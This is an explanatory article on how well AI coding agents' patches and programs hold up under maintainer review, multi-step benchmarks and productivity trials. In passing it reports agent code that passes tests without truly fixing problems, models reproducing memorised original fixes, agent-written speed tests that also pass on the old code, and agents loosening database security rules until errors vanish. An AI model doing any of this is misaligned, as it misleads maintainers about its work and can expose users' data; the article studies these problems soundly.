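Visitors who vote on web apps never see the code, but software projects have maintainers who read a change before accepting it. Maintainers may look after a project for years, so they care whether a change will be easy to understand and alter later, as well as whether it works today. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes they reviewed, even though all of the changes had passed a well-known benchmark's tests.

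### A bug report, a patch and two sets of tests

The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real issue, which is a bug report or feature request. One issue reported that the algebra program SymPy crashed when a user gave one of its functions the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

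The patch must pass two sets of hidden tests to count. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the SymPy issue, it runs the function on the same expression and checks the answer. The second set catches regressions, because it passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified with the original benchmark's creators because many of the original tasks were unfair (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three judging each, and threw out 68.3%. The final 500 are mostly small jobs. The developers estimated that fewer than one in ten would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

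By February 2026 the best models passed 80.9% of the tasks, but that doesn't necessarily mean an agent could deal with four out of five issues in a project like SymPy.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

Merging a patch means adding it to a project's main code, and a pull request (PR) is a proposal to do so. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (software testing). They reviewed 296 AI patches covering 95 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

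The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. It told them that the patches had passed automatic tests, and asked them to overlook missing new tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any. For the main results, any patch that failed the benchmark's tests counted as rejected.

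Reviewers disagree with each other, and they may be stricter in an experiment than in real life. METR therefore mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

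Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of issues, and maintainers accept its patches on 24%. The raw gap is 36 percentage points. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate to 24 ÷ 0.68, or about 35%, which narrows the gap to 25 points. These numbers are invented, but METR's average gap was similar, at 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it, with a standard error of 2.7.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers needlessly reject 32% of good AI patches, the same rate as for good human patches, and never accept bad ones. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. In the invented example, the gap would then be between 16 and 30 points, so a gap remains even at the low end.

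Overly strict reviewers don't explain the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments either. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and METR tried counting every patch above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the individual reviewer's.

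It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a growing gap. The gap narrowed in scikit-learn.

### What the reviewers objected to

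The mildest common reason for rejection was poor code quality, such as clumsy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, some patches fixed the issue but broke other code. Others didn't properly solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. This can happen because tests cover only the inputs their authors thought of.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its test-passing patches failed at their core function. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was hardly higher, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Claude models.

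METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, includes an example of correct code that was still unacceptable. The task was to add a function to stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library. The function had to cut a piece out of a text without splitting characters, which is harder than it sounds because a computer may store a single emoji of a family as several joined symbols. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's function passed all 26 of the human author's tests, which covered emoji, Hindi and Chinese.

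The library already had a function for counting such characters, but the agent wrote its own. It also added input checks that the project didn't need. The patch lacked adequate tests and documentation, and it broke the project's formatting rules. The reviewer thought a person could fix all this in 15 minutes. Until someone did, the library would have had two pieces of code for the same job, and maintainers would have had to remember the agent's version whenever they changed the original.

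The 2025 study used 18 issues from two projects. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of the issues. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 patches and found none that a project could merge without changes.

Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, so that zero is weak evidence of a worse result than the later one. Even if each of the four had a 50% chance of acceptance, all four would be rejected about 6% of the time. The reviewers also applied a stricter standard. They counted missing tests as a fault, and all four patches had it.

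METR estimated that the four patches needed an average of 26 minutes of repair work each, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the issues. By this very rough estimate, the agent had saved about two thirds of the work on the tasks where it passed the tests, while someone who looked only at the test results would have thought it had saved all of it.

### First drafts and finished work

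METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas the 47 human patches were the final versions that projects had merged. Human contributors usually revise a patch in response to the maintainer's objections. An agent told "we already have a function for that" might well have fixed the problem in a minute, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality faults.

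The reviews were also somewhat artificial. The issues were old, the projects' usual automatic checks were unavailable, and maintainers may have recognised some human patches, which would make the baseline too high. The study covered one way of running the agents on part of one benchmark.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to the agents of December 2026. Joel Becker, a co-author, made much the same point on X, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. He expects even a tenfold gap to close quickly if capabilities keep doubling every three to six months.

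The study does show that anyone who took a 60% score to mean that maintainers could merge the agent's patches for 60% of issues would have been wrong by a factor of about two. It would have been much closer to conclude that the agent could usually produce a good draft.

### Newer models and stricter criteria

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's review with the models of late 2026. The closest thing is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and listed what they would require before merging. A patch that misses any blocking requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score is based on the weighted criteria it meets. Tests check some criteria and an AI model judges others, so the maintainers don't read each patch.

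The agents also get the project's rules on style and testing, so a lack of those rules can't explain their failures, as it might in METR's study. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

One subtle failure occurred in a C++ project where all warnings were supposed to go through a single new function, LOG_WARNING. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude used the new function for the first line and sent the others straight to the screen's error output. A user would see the same text either way. But if a maintainer later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each warning. No test of the program's present behaviour could find this fault, and such faults may pile up when an agent keeps extending its own code.

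Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A patch can't score more than 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have met every blocking requirement in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The scores are not the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

That is hard to judge without a human baseline. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. Cognition also sells a coding agent and competes with the companies whose models it ranks.

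Merge rates in real projects look much better. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that projects merged 84.3% of pull requests from Claude, 73.5% from OpenAI's Codex and 43% from Devin. These figures don't contradict METR's, because people chose which jobs to give the agents and could ask for corrections before merging. The figures measure what agents achieve with that help, which is what most developers want to know, but not what share of a project's issues an agent could resolve alone.

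Maintainers can also be misled. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged patches that agents had written to make programs faster. Nine produced no significant speedup or made the program slower. Many of the patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they were no evidence of an improvement. Unless they measured the speed, maintainers who saw a plausible explanation and passing tests had little reason to doubt a patch.

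*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that they later needed fixes at 1.62 times the odds of human ones in the same projects. If 10% of human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. The difference is modest, and the same agent usually supplied the fix. However, the pull requests that would need fixing looked almost the same as the others when they were merged.

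### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The maintainers in METR's study reviewed other people's patches. An earlier METR experiment suggests that developers who work with an AI themselves can badly misjudge how much it helps, even though they should be better placed to judge.

This trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks for which the developers could use AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

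Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even at the lower end, the developers were wrong to think AI had sped them up. Nobody did the same task twice, so they had no direct comparison, like the students who tried only one version of a cash machine. The repair times from the 2025 review suggest another reason. If a patch appears within minutes but then needs half an hour of tidying up, developers may remember the quick patch more easily than the repairs. This is a guess, though METR does think the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown a little less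 surprising.

The trial's speed result is out of date, so the trial is now mainly of interest for the misjudgment. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The raw figures now suggested a time saving of 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown). Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust these results.

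The true savings were probably larger than the trial measured. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, and excluding such tasks leaves out the largest savings. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

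Self-reported gains are much larger. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The respondents may be right this time that AI helps, but the first trial is a good reason not to rely on their estimates of how much.

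METR has since tried a method that depends less on anyone's impression, because it measures how fast a program runs. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all had eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot only compares one model with another.

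Faster coding doesn't necessarily produce more finished software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined records from 718 companies and found that coding agents raised coding productivity. But after companies adopted the agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision, which offset part of the gain.

### Tests that reject good code

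Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

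In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One task was to make pylint, a program that checks Python code, use more of the information in that code when drawing diagrams. The tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that didn't appear in the issue. An agent could solve the problem correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

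In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the agent's instructions didn't mention. In one case, the original SymPy patch had fixed three bugs. The agent received a description of only one of them but had to fix all three to pass.

Agents can pass such tests if they have memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning drew on the project's later release notes for a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't mention. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original fixes. Unfair tests lower scores and memorization raises them, so the score alone doesn't show the net effect.

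OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Most of the faults again made the tasks unfair, but some tests were so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of the 80.3% score, so at least ten points must have come from broken tasks.

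OpenAI's findings seem to clash with METR's. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But the sample was small and not random, and the true share of issues with a valid patch could be as high as 19%. The two organisations were also looking for different errors. METR mainly reviewed patches that had passed, so it could find undeserved successes. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified tasks that a strong model kept failing, where undeserved failures are concentrated.

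Which error matters more depends on the agent. A weak agent fails mostly because its code is wrong, so unfair tests lower its score only slightly. An agent that passes 80% has few failures, and unfair tests may account for a large part of them. Many of the patches that passed may still be ones a maintainer would send back.

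## Making an agent extend its own program

A maintainer who rejects working code for being clumsy is predicting that the next change will be harder than it needs to be. The direct way to test that prediction is to make the next change and then several more, which two recent benchmarks require coding agents to do. In SlopCodeBench, an agent writes a small program and then extends it two to seven times. In EvoWeb, an agent handles ten successive requests for one web app. Each step starts from the agent's own earlier code, so the agent has to deal with any poor decisions it made early on, as the hairdresser's agent would when the salon hires a second hairdresser.

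### A code search tool in five steps

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems, written by hand and divided into 196 steps. At each step, the agent gets a new specification and the folder with its own code, but it can't see the tests or any record of its earlier reasoning. The specification describes only what the program should accept and print, so the agent has to decide how to organise the code.

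One of the problems is a tool for searching source code:

1. The tool searches Python files for an exact text or a regular expression, a pattern that can match many similar texts. For each match, it prints the file, the position and the text it found.
2. It also has to search JavaScript and C++ files, and a rule may apply to only some of the languages.
3. Rules can now describe the structure of code, using placeholders. The rule `$X == $X` finds every place where a program compares something with itself, such as `total == total`, but not `total == price`.
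4. The tool has to rewrite the code it finds, and deal with rewrites that conflict.
5. It has to support Go, Rust and Java as well.

The third step is a big change because the tool now has to work out the structure of the code instead of just comparing characters. An agent that wrote everything around Python text in step one has to rewrite much more in steps two, three and five than an agent that gave each language its own replaceable part. Neither could know the later requirements in advance, and developers usually don't either. In one solution, nearly all the decisions ended up in a single 117-line function, with a branch for every kind of rule inside one loop.

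### Three pass rates for the same code

GPT 5.5 did best of the 15 models in the paper, but how good its result looks depends on which tests have to pass.

| What has to pass | Steps (of 196) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of behaviour stated or shown in the specification | 131 | 66.8% |
| All tests written for the new step | 55 | 28.1% |
| All tests, including those from earlier steps | 29 | 14.8% |

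No model got through all the steps of even one problem on the strictest count.

Three quarters of the drop from 66.8% to 14.8% (76 of 102 steps) occurs before tests from earlier steps are counted, so most of the drop doesn't come from the agent breaking its earlier work. In those 76 steps, the agent built what the specification described but failed on an edge case or a faulty input that it should have worked out for itself. The other 26 steps failed solely because of tests from earlier steps. Even some of those failures aren't regressions, since an agent that makes a mistake in step two and never repairs it will fail the same test in steps three, four and five.

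All-or-nothing scoring also lowers scores on programs with many tests. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would pass all of 50 tests about 36% of the time, and all of 150 tests about 5% of the time. In practice, one fault often causes several tests to fail, so the true figures would be higher, but they would still fall as tests were added. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) scored four newer models on SlopCodeBench by the share of hidden tests they passed and described the results as near saturation, meaning little room was left to improve.

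The benchmark looks almost solved under one way of scoring and almost untouched under another, but neither measures the share of programs that somebody could use. Strict scoring treats all failures alike, even though a failed test about the order of search results may not matter to anyone and a fault that rewrites the wrong lines of a file could destroy a day's work. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's criteria did mark which faults would block a merge.

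Later models have hardly raised the strict score. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the project, lists GPT 6 Astra at 16.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 14.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 13.3% on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. GPT 6 Astra's lead over GPT 5.5 is three steps out of 196, which could easily be luck. Opus 5.5 did improve on the behaviour stated in the specification, scoring 74.0%.

This is unusually slow progress for a coding benchmark. Agents may be stuck on edge cases, or some hidden tests may require details that nobody could infer, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed every problem to confirm that it was solvable in principle, but they give no scores for human programmers, so it is hard to tell how much of the missing 84% a careful person would solve.

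### Putting a number on untidy code

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. Their first measure, structural erosion, tracks whether complexity becomes concentrated in a few functions, the named pieces of a program. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop typically adds 1.

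mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Here is an invented search tool with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find matches | 8 | 36 | 48 |
| Read the rules | 4 | 25 | 20 |
| Print the results | 3 | 16 | 12 |

No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. The agent then adds three languages by putting more branches into the first function, which grows to 64 lines and a complexity of 16. Its mass is now 16 × 8 = 128 out of a total of 160, so erosion rises to 0.80. If the agent had put the new branches into a second function with 36 lines and a complexity of 8, erosion would have stayed at 0, even though the program would contain about as many decisions. An agent can therefore lower the score just by splitting long functions.

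The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. If 50 of a program's 200 lines match a pattern and 40 are duplicates, with 10 lines in both groups, verbosity is (50 + 40 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0.40.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In the clearest example, Claude Opus 4.7 extended a program called forge over eight steps. The program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the last step, Claude had replaced that tool with a hand-written loop that handled seven options, each with its own copy of the same two branches.

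### Compared with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues checked whether this is normal for software by taking the same measurements on 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks.

| | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects, latest version | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Agents' programs, all steps | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human projects' code. Popularity made little difference among the human projects. Those with over 10,000 stars on GitHub averaged 0.37 for erosion, and the hobby projects averaged 0.33. Only 18 of the 473 human projects exceeded the agents' average verbosity. High verbosity can be a deliberate choice, as in one of those 18, the well-known machine-learning library transformers, which keeps a separate, largely duplicated file for each family of AI models.

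The paper also reports that erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' programs as in the human projects. This comparison is weaker, because it sets one step of an agent's work, often a whole new feature, against the gap between two sampled commits in a human project, and a commit may change only one line. The comparison of erosion levels has a similar but milder problem, because people didn't write the same 36 programs. The agents wrote small new programs, while many of the human projects are large and old.

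Part of the difference also comes from what the agents were asked to do. The standard instruction told them to implement a program that fully solves the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." Orlanski and colleagues tried two longer instructions with three GPT models. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as enormous functions and needless checks. The other told the agent to plan before writing code and to tidy up afterwards. These are the results for GPT 5.5:

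| Instructions | Erosion | Verbosity | Steps passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| Avoid bad habits | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

With a page of advice, GPT 5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project and nearly as concise, so the sloppiness was evidently not a fixed limit of the model. But the advice mostly improved the code at the start, and quality still tended to decline from step to step. With the list of bad habits, only GPT 5.4's code improved between the first step and the last. The longer instructions also raised the cost per step by about 12% on average.

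The last column shows no sign that tidier programs work better. GPT 5.5's tidier programs passed all their tests less often, and the advice didn't help the other two models by this measure either. In the standard runs, erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the following step (−0.018). The number of lines correlated more strongly with that pass rate (−0.212), and it was also the best predictor of how much the next step would cost (0.502, against 0.167 for erosion).

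### Ten requests for one web app

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test on 32 web apps, with ten requests per app worded as an ordinary user would write them. The first request describes the app, and the other nine add features adapted from real websites. Unlike in SlopCodeBench, the agent keeps its conversation history. It has up to 20 turns per request, where a turn is one round of thinking and using a tool.

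In one app, a page that collects a person's links, the sixth request is for a button that pins a link to the top of its group. Unpinning the link should return it to its previous position. The request also includes buttons that move links up and down, and the page preview should match the new order.

After every follow-up request, an AI agent opens the app in a browser and runs five tests. Three cover the new feature, such as whether an unpinned link returns to its old place. A fourth checks that the feature works with an earlier one, in this case the preview from request three. The fifth repeats a test from an earlier request. A pass earns 1, a partial pass 0.5 and a failure 0, and the score for the request is the average.

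The main measure, called Grade, takes into account that people give up on bad software. Suppose an agent's first three requests score 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9, for an average of 0.83. Now imagine users with every level of tolerance between 0 and 1, all equally common. A user with a threshold of 0.7 leaves once a request has scored below 0.7. Everyone stays for the second request, but its score of 0.6 drives away the 40% of users whose thresholds are higher. The 0.9 for the third request therefore counts for only 60% of them:

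Grade = (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.71

In general, each request's score is multiplied by the lowest score before it, and the results are averaged, so an early failure lowers the Grade more than a late one. With the same scores in the order 0.6, 1.0, 0.9, the average is still 0.83, but 40% of users leave after the first request and the Grade falls to 0.58.

Claude Fable 5 had the highest Grade of 14 models, at 0.694, and Kimi K3 was nearly level at 0.684. GPT 5.6 Sol followed with 0.622, and the weakest model scored 0.162. As with SlopCodeBench, how capable a model looks depends on the scoring. Fable 5 would score 0.897, its average, if users tolerated anything, and 0.208 if they left after the first imperfect request. Other assumptions about tolerance give scores in between, so 0.694 is a reasonable convention for ranking models but not a forecast of how many customers an app would keep.

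Fable 5 may have had an advantage because it also wrote the follow-up requests and their tests. Nukrai and colleagues had three models from other companies judge the apps, and Fable 5 stayed first with each. This makes favouritism by the judge unlikely, but a model might still interpret its own requests more accurately. If so, the advantage was not large enough to put Fable 5 clearly ahead of Kimi K3.

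### Features that have to work together

The agents did worse at connecting a new feature to an old one than at building the new feature. For the eight models in this comparison, the average Grade was 0.58 on repeated tests, 0.55 on tests of new features and 0.51 on tests that combined features. The differences are small, but the order was the same for every model. Among the last three requests, scores were also lower for those that depended on more earlier features.

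The true gap may be larger than the measured one. When engineers rechecked 300 of the tests, they agreed exactly with the AI judge on 87.7%. In their sample, the judge gave tests of new features and tests of combined features the same average score, 0.77. The engineers gave the tests of combined features an average of 0.72, so the judge had scored these tests, which were the hardest, slightly too high.

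Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models, often gave each page its own copy of the data. If it had built the booking app this way, the calendar and the reminders might each have their own list of appointments. Both pages would look right at first, but when the hairdresser added a booking in the calendar, the customer would never get a reminder. Fable 5's failures were more often wrong values or wrong styling.

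Features that worked once usually kept working. When the judge repeated tests that an app had passed earlier, the app passed 94.8% of them again. That is better than you might expect from talk of agents wrecking their own code, and some of the remaining 5.2% will be the judge's mistakes. Still, if ten features each had an independent 5.2% chance of breaking, at least one would break about 41% of the time.

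EvoWeb also shows that a successful build is weak evidence that an app works. Building translates and packages the code so that a browser can load it. A failed build stops this process, so the agent can hardly overlook it, but a runtime error appears only when somebody opens or uses the part of the app that contains it. Build failures stayed rare for most models across the ten requests, while runtime errors became more frequent as the apps grew. The extreme case was the small model Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which left a failed build after 2.5% of requests and an app with runtime errors after 36.6%. The figures for Fable 5 were 0% and 0.5%. Even an app that never crashes may do the wrong thing. GPT 5.6 Terra's apps had runtime errors after only 1.2% of requests, yet its Grade was just 0.488.

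### The same task on different code

Scores could fall because of the agent's earlier code or because later requests are harder. Two studies separate these explanations by giving an agent the same task twice, starting once from human-written code and once from agent-written code.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on code from real projects. The models first restored functions that the researchers had removed, and the restored code had to pass the project's existing tests. They then tried to resolve an issue in the same part of the program, starting from either the agent-written version or the original. They did worse on agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points, and as well or better in the other four. Each model attempted every task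 only once per version, so the individual figures are rough.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested agents on 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. The agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes than when they built on the developers'. All ten combinations of agent and model did worse when building on their own changes. The gap was 14.0 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass.

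Agents did worse when they started from their own code because that code was often already broken. Two thirds of their starting versions failed tests from earlier tasks, and nobody told the next agent to repair them. In one project, an agent split its input into lines incorrectly. Given the next task, it reused the faulty code and failed again, although it had solved that task when it started from the developers' version. The disadvantage disappeared where the agent's earlier code passed all its tests and hadn't already solved the next task. In those cases, agents did 2.7 points better with their own code, though that could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

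This seems at first to conflict with Patel and colleagues' study, in which agent code had passed its tests and still caused trouble. But they found that standard measures of complexity didn't explain the difference. The clearest signs were small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors. For example, a function may accept an empty name that the original rejected, and no test fails until a later feature relies on the rejection. In both studies, the trouble seems to come mainly from code that behaves wrongly or a little differently, and much less from ugly code.

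### Does an AI mind the mess?

If an agent will maintain the program, a person may never have to read the 240-line function. Two further experiments suggest that untidy code hinders agents less than a human maintainer would expect.

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made a tidy and a messy version of each of six programs, with the same behavior in both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It succeeded about equally often on both, but on the tidy code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to define tidiness. The similar success rates are more believable because the company would have benefited more from a finding that messy code makes agents fail.

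Chapados and colleagues tried to keep the code tidy as the agent worked. After each change, a program gave the agent a list of functions that had become too complex and new lines that its own tests had missed. On SlopCodeBench, the erosion of GPT-6 Luna's code was about 0.01 with this feedback, compared with 0.70 with a general reminder that contained no measurements. Erosion also ended up close to zero for the other three models. Across all four, the share of hidden tests passed changed by −1.7 points (−3.6 to +0.1), which shows no sign of improvement and possibly a small decline.

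Much of the improvement came from the loophole in the worked example. When the researchers merged functions called only once back into the code that called them, only 8–18% of the reduction in erosion remained for three of the models. But those models' programs contained 14–21% fewer branches overall, so some of the simplification was real.

Structure may still matter to an agent, since the programs in SlopCodeBench are small and the changes Pan and colleagues studied had a median length of 17 lines. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger programs that go through many more changes. That is plausible and fits Lin's experience with FastRender, but nobody has yet tested it in a controlled experiment of that size.

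### When a person steers the work

When people extend code that others wrote with AI, the results look better than SlopCodeBench would suggest. *Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025) describes a two-part experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first part, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, a randomised trial, new participants developed the results further without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as those who inherited code written without AI, and produced code of similar quality, with no statistically significant difference in either.

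*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He and colleagues, 2025) compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but this advantage faded. Their code also became more complex and drew more automatic warnings. Those increases lasted, and He and colleagues attribute much of the later slowdown to them. Because the projects chose whether to adopt Cursor, this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial.

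The two findings can both be right, because Borg's participants inherited one feature and changed it once, while the projects in He's study accumulated AI-assisted changes over months. Complexity may also be worse for people than for agents. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds using a few more tokens, but a person has to keep all its branches in mind while changing one of them.

A developer who steers an agent does several things that the benchmarks leave out. The most important is probably catching a fault before the next feature depends on it, because inherited faults explained most of the loss in Pan and colleagues' study. A developer can also share plans early. For example, telling the agent in step one that the search tool will later support six languages makes the problem much easier. Finally, a developer can reject a bad solution, as METR's maintainers often did.

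Both benchmarks lack feedback, which is a fair objection to using them to predict how agents perform in ordinary work. An EvoWeb user whose unpinned link ends up in the wrong place asks for the next feature without mentioning the problem, while a real user would complain. Even without complaints, the apps later fully passed 21% of the tests they had failed the first time.

Human corrections aren't always enough, however. Islam, Ali and colleagues built the 109 tasks in *VibeSWEBench* from real sessions in which an agent had failed, and kept the human's corrections in the instructions. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, still scored only 20.9% overall, and 2.6% on building something from scratch. Sessions that went wrong are bound to contain harder work than average, so these scores are weak evidence of how often corrections succeed in general.

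An agent may need less steering if it can check its own work, as Claude could when it compared Rašić's browser with Chromium. The agents in SlopCodeBench could write their own tests but had no finished program to check them against.

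## Apps that worked and exposed their users' data

A developer who steers an agent can reject only the faults they notice. Most security faults are hard to notice because they usually appear only when someone sends a request that the app's own screens never send.

### One customer, then two

Suppose the hairdresser's app has a page where customers keep notes for their next visit, such as a phone number or an allergy to hair dye. The maker tests it with one account, Anna's, which has three notes. Like many AI-built apps, this app has no server program of its own, so the page in Anna's browser fetches her notes directly from a hosted database.

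The database should also check every request against a rule, such as "return a note only to the customer who wrote it". Developers call this row-level security because the rule applies to each row of a table. If the agent never wrote the rule, the database returns any row to anyone who requests it.

| Request | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, the only customer, opens her page | Anna's 3 notes | Anna's 3 notes |
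| Ben joins, writes 2 notes and opens his page | Ben's 2 notes | Ben's 2 notes |
| Ben's account asks for everybody's notes | Ben's 2 notes | All 5 notes |

When Anna is the only customer, "everybody's notes" and "Anna's notes" are the same list, so testing with her account can't reveal a difference between the two versions. Even after Ben joins, both customers see the right pages.

A rule that is too strict is much easier to notice than one that is too loose, because it leaves Anna's page empty. So an agent that keeps changing the code until the visible errors stop will tend to loosen rules and rarely tighten them.

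### The Lovable apps

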